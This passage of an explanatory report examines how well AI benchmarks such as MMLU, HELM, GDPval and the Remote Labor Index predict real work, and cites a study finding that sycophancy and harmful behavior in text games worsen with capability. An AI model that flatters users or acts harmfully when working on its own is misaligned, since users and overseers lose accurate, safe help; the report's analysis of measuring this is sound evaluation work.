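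Hong and colleagues caution that 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements. They also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The remaining tasks are still difficult for models, so the result is lower than it would be for all of Epoch's work.

Newer models did not change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard for employees. The index may put models in roughly the right order for this work, but no score on it marks the point at which a model can do the work unsupervised. Eleven tasks from one research organization are too few to represent office work in general.

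The results are similar for freelance work. On the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether an AI agent's work on a paid project, such as an architectural design or an animation, is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The two models had ranked in the same order on the hardest FrontierMath problems, but their high scores there were a very poor guide to how many freelance projects either could complete.

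Like exam scores, scores on a benchmark made of work tasks may not predict how models rank on new tasks. Mercor, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, added new, private tasks to GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Fable 5 came last of five models on the public tasks, with 78.6%, and first on the extended test, with 65.3%. The other four were within 1.5 points of each other on the public tasks, so only Fable 5's change in rank stands out. Contamination or tuning on the public tasks could explain it, but so could a difference in the kind of work tested. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that private tests are needed.

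### What MMLU and HELM's general leaderboards leave out

MMLU doesn't test whether a model can use tools, and neither do the five tests on HELM Capabilities, which all grade a written response. Mai and Attia list tool use, realistic conversations and documents with images among the gaps in HELM Long Context. HELM's general leaderboards therefore provide little evidence of whether a model can search for missing information, operate software or recover from its own mistakes.

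Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a task has 50 steps, any mistake makes the model fail, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, of its tasks. At 98% per step, it completes only 36.4%. Two models one point apart on a short test could be about 24 points apart on long tasks. Real models can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, which would change these figures, but MMLU can't measure that ability either.

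Newer tests address some of these gaps. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. MMLU doesn't measure how long a model takes. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes MirrorCode, a test of long coding tasks built by Epoch AI and METR, which evaluates AI models.

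Long tasks with tools are only part of what people use models for. Kan and colleagues, for instance, deliberately left government and real estate out of GDPx, so a high rank on it may be no more relevant to a civil servant than a high rank on MMLU.

### Capability scores and safety

A reader might assume that the most capable model is also the safest, or that a high score on a safety benchmark shows special attention to safety. Ren and colleagues tested both ideas by calculating the rank correlation between each chat model's capability score and its results on safety benchmarks. They reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant safer behavior:

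| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, with enough information | Answering questions about social groups | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, without enough information | Not filling the gap with a stereotype | −0.37 |
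| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with the capability score at least as strongly as scores on most capability tests correlate with each other. A developer could raise its results on them by training a larger model, then present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Some of the questions in MMLU's moral scenarios came from ETHICS, so closely related questions count as a safety test in ETHICS and as an exam subject in MMLU.

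On BBQ, more capable models did better when the question contained the answer, which mainly tests reading, and tended to do worse when it didn't. HELM's 2022 BBQ results showed a similar pattern, which a combined score can hide.

The choice of metric can also turn a safety measure into a capability measure. On MMLU, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure of calibration similar to HELM's. With the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the outcomes, the correlation was 0.955. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but if we score only the confidence in the chosen answer, the first gets a better Brier score (0.09 against 0.24, where lower is better) only because it is more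 accurate.

A safety property can still matter when scores on its test correlate highly with capability. A hospital benefits from a model that repeats fewer medical misconceptions, even if the improvement came from general training. The high correlation only means that the test provides little information beyond capability. A low correlation doesn't show that a safety test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

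With only 26 models, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval for CrowS-Pairs runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the true correlation could be above or below 0.4, Ren and colleagues' cutoff for a low correlation. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have trained against problems such as sycophancy. Still, the strong negative correlation for sycophancy is enough to reject the assumption that safety automatically improves with capability.

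A top rank on MMLU or HELM Capabilities is some evidence that a model will avoid common misconceptions and recognize moral norms, but not that it will resist flattering its users, treat groups equally, or avoid harmful actions when it works on its own. Buyers who care about those behaviors need results from tests of each one, run on the model they plan to use.
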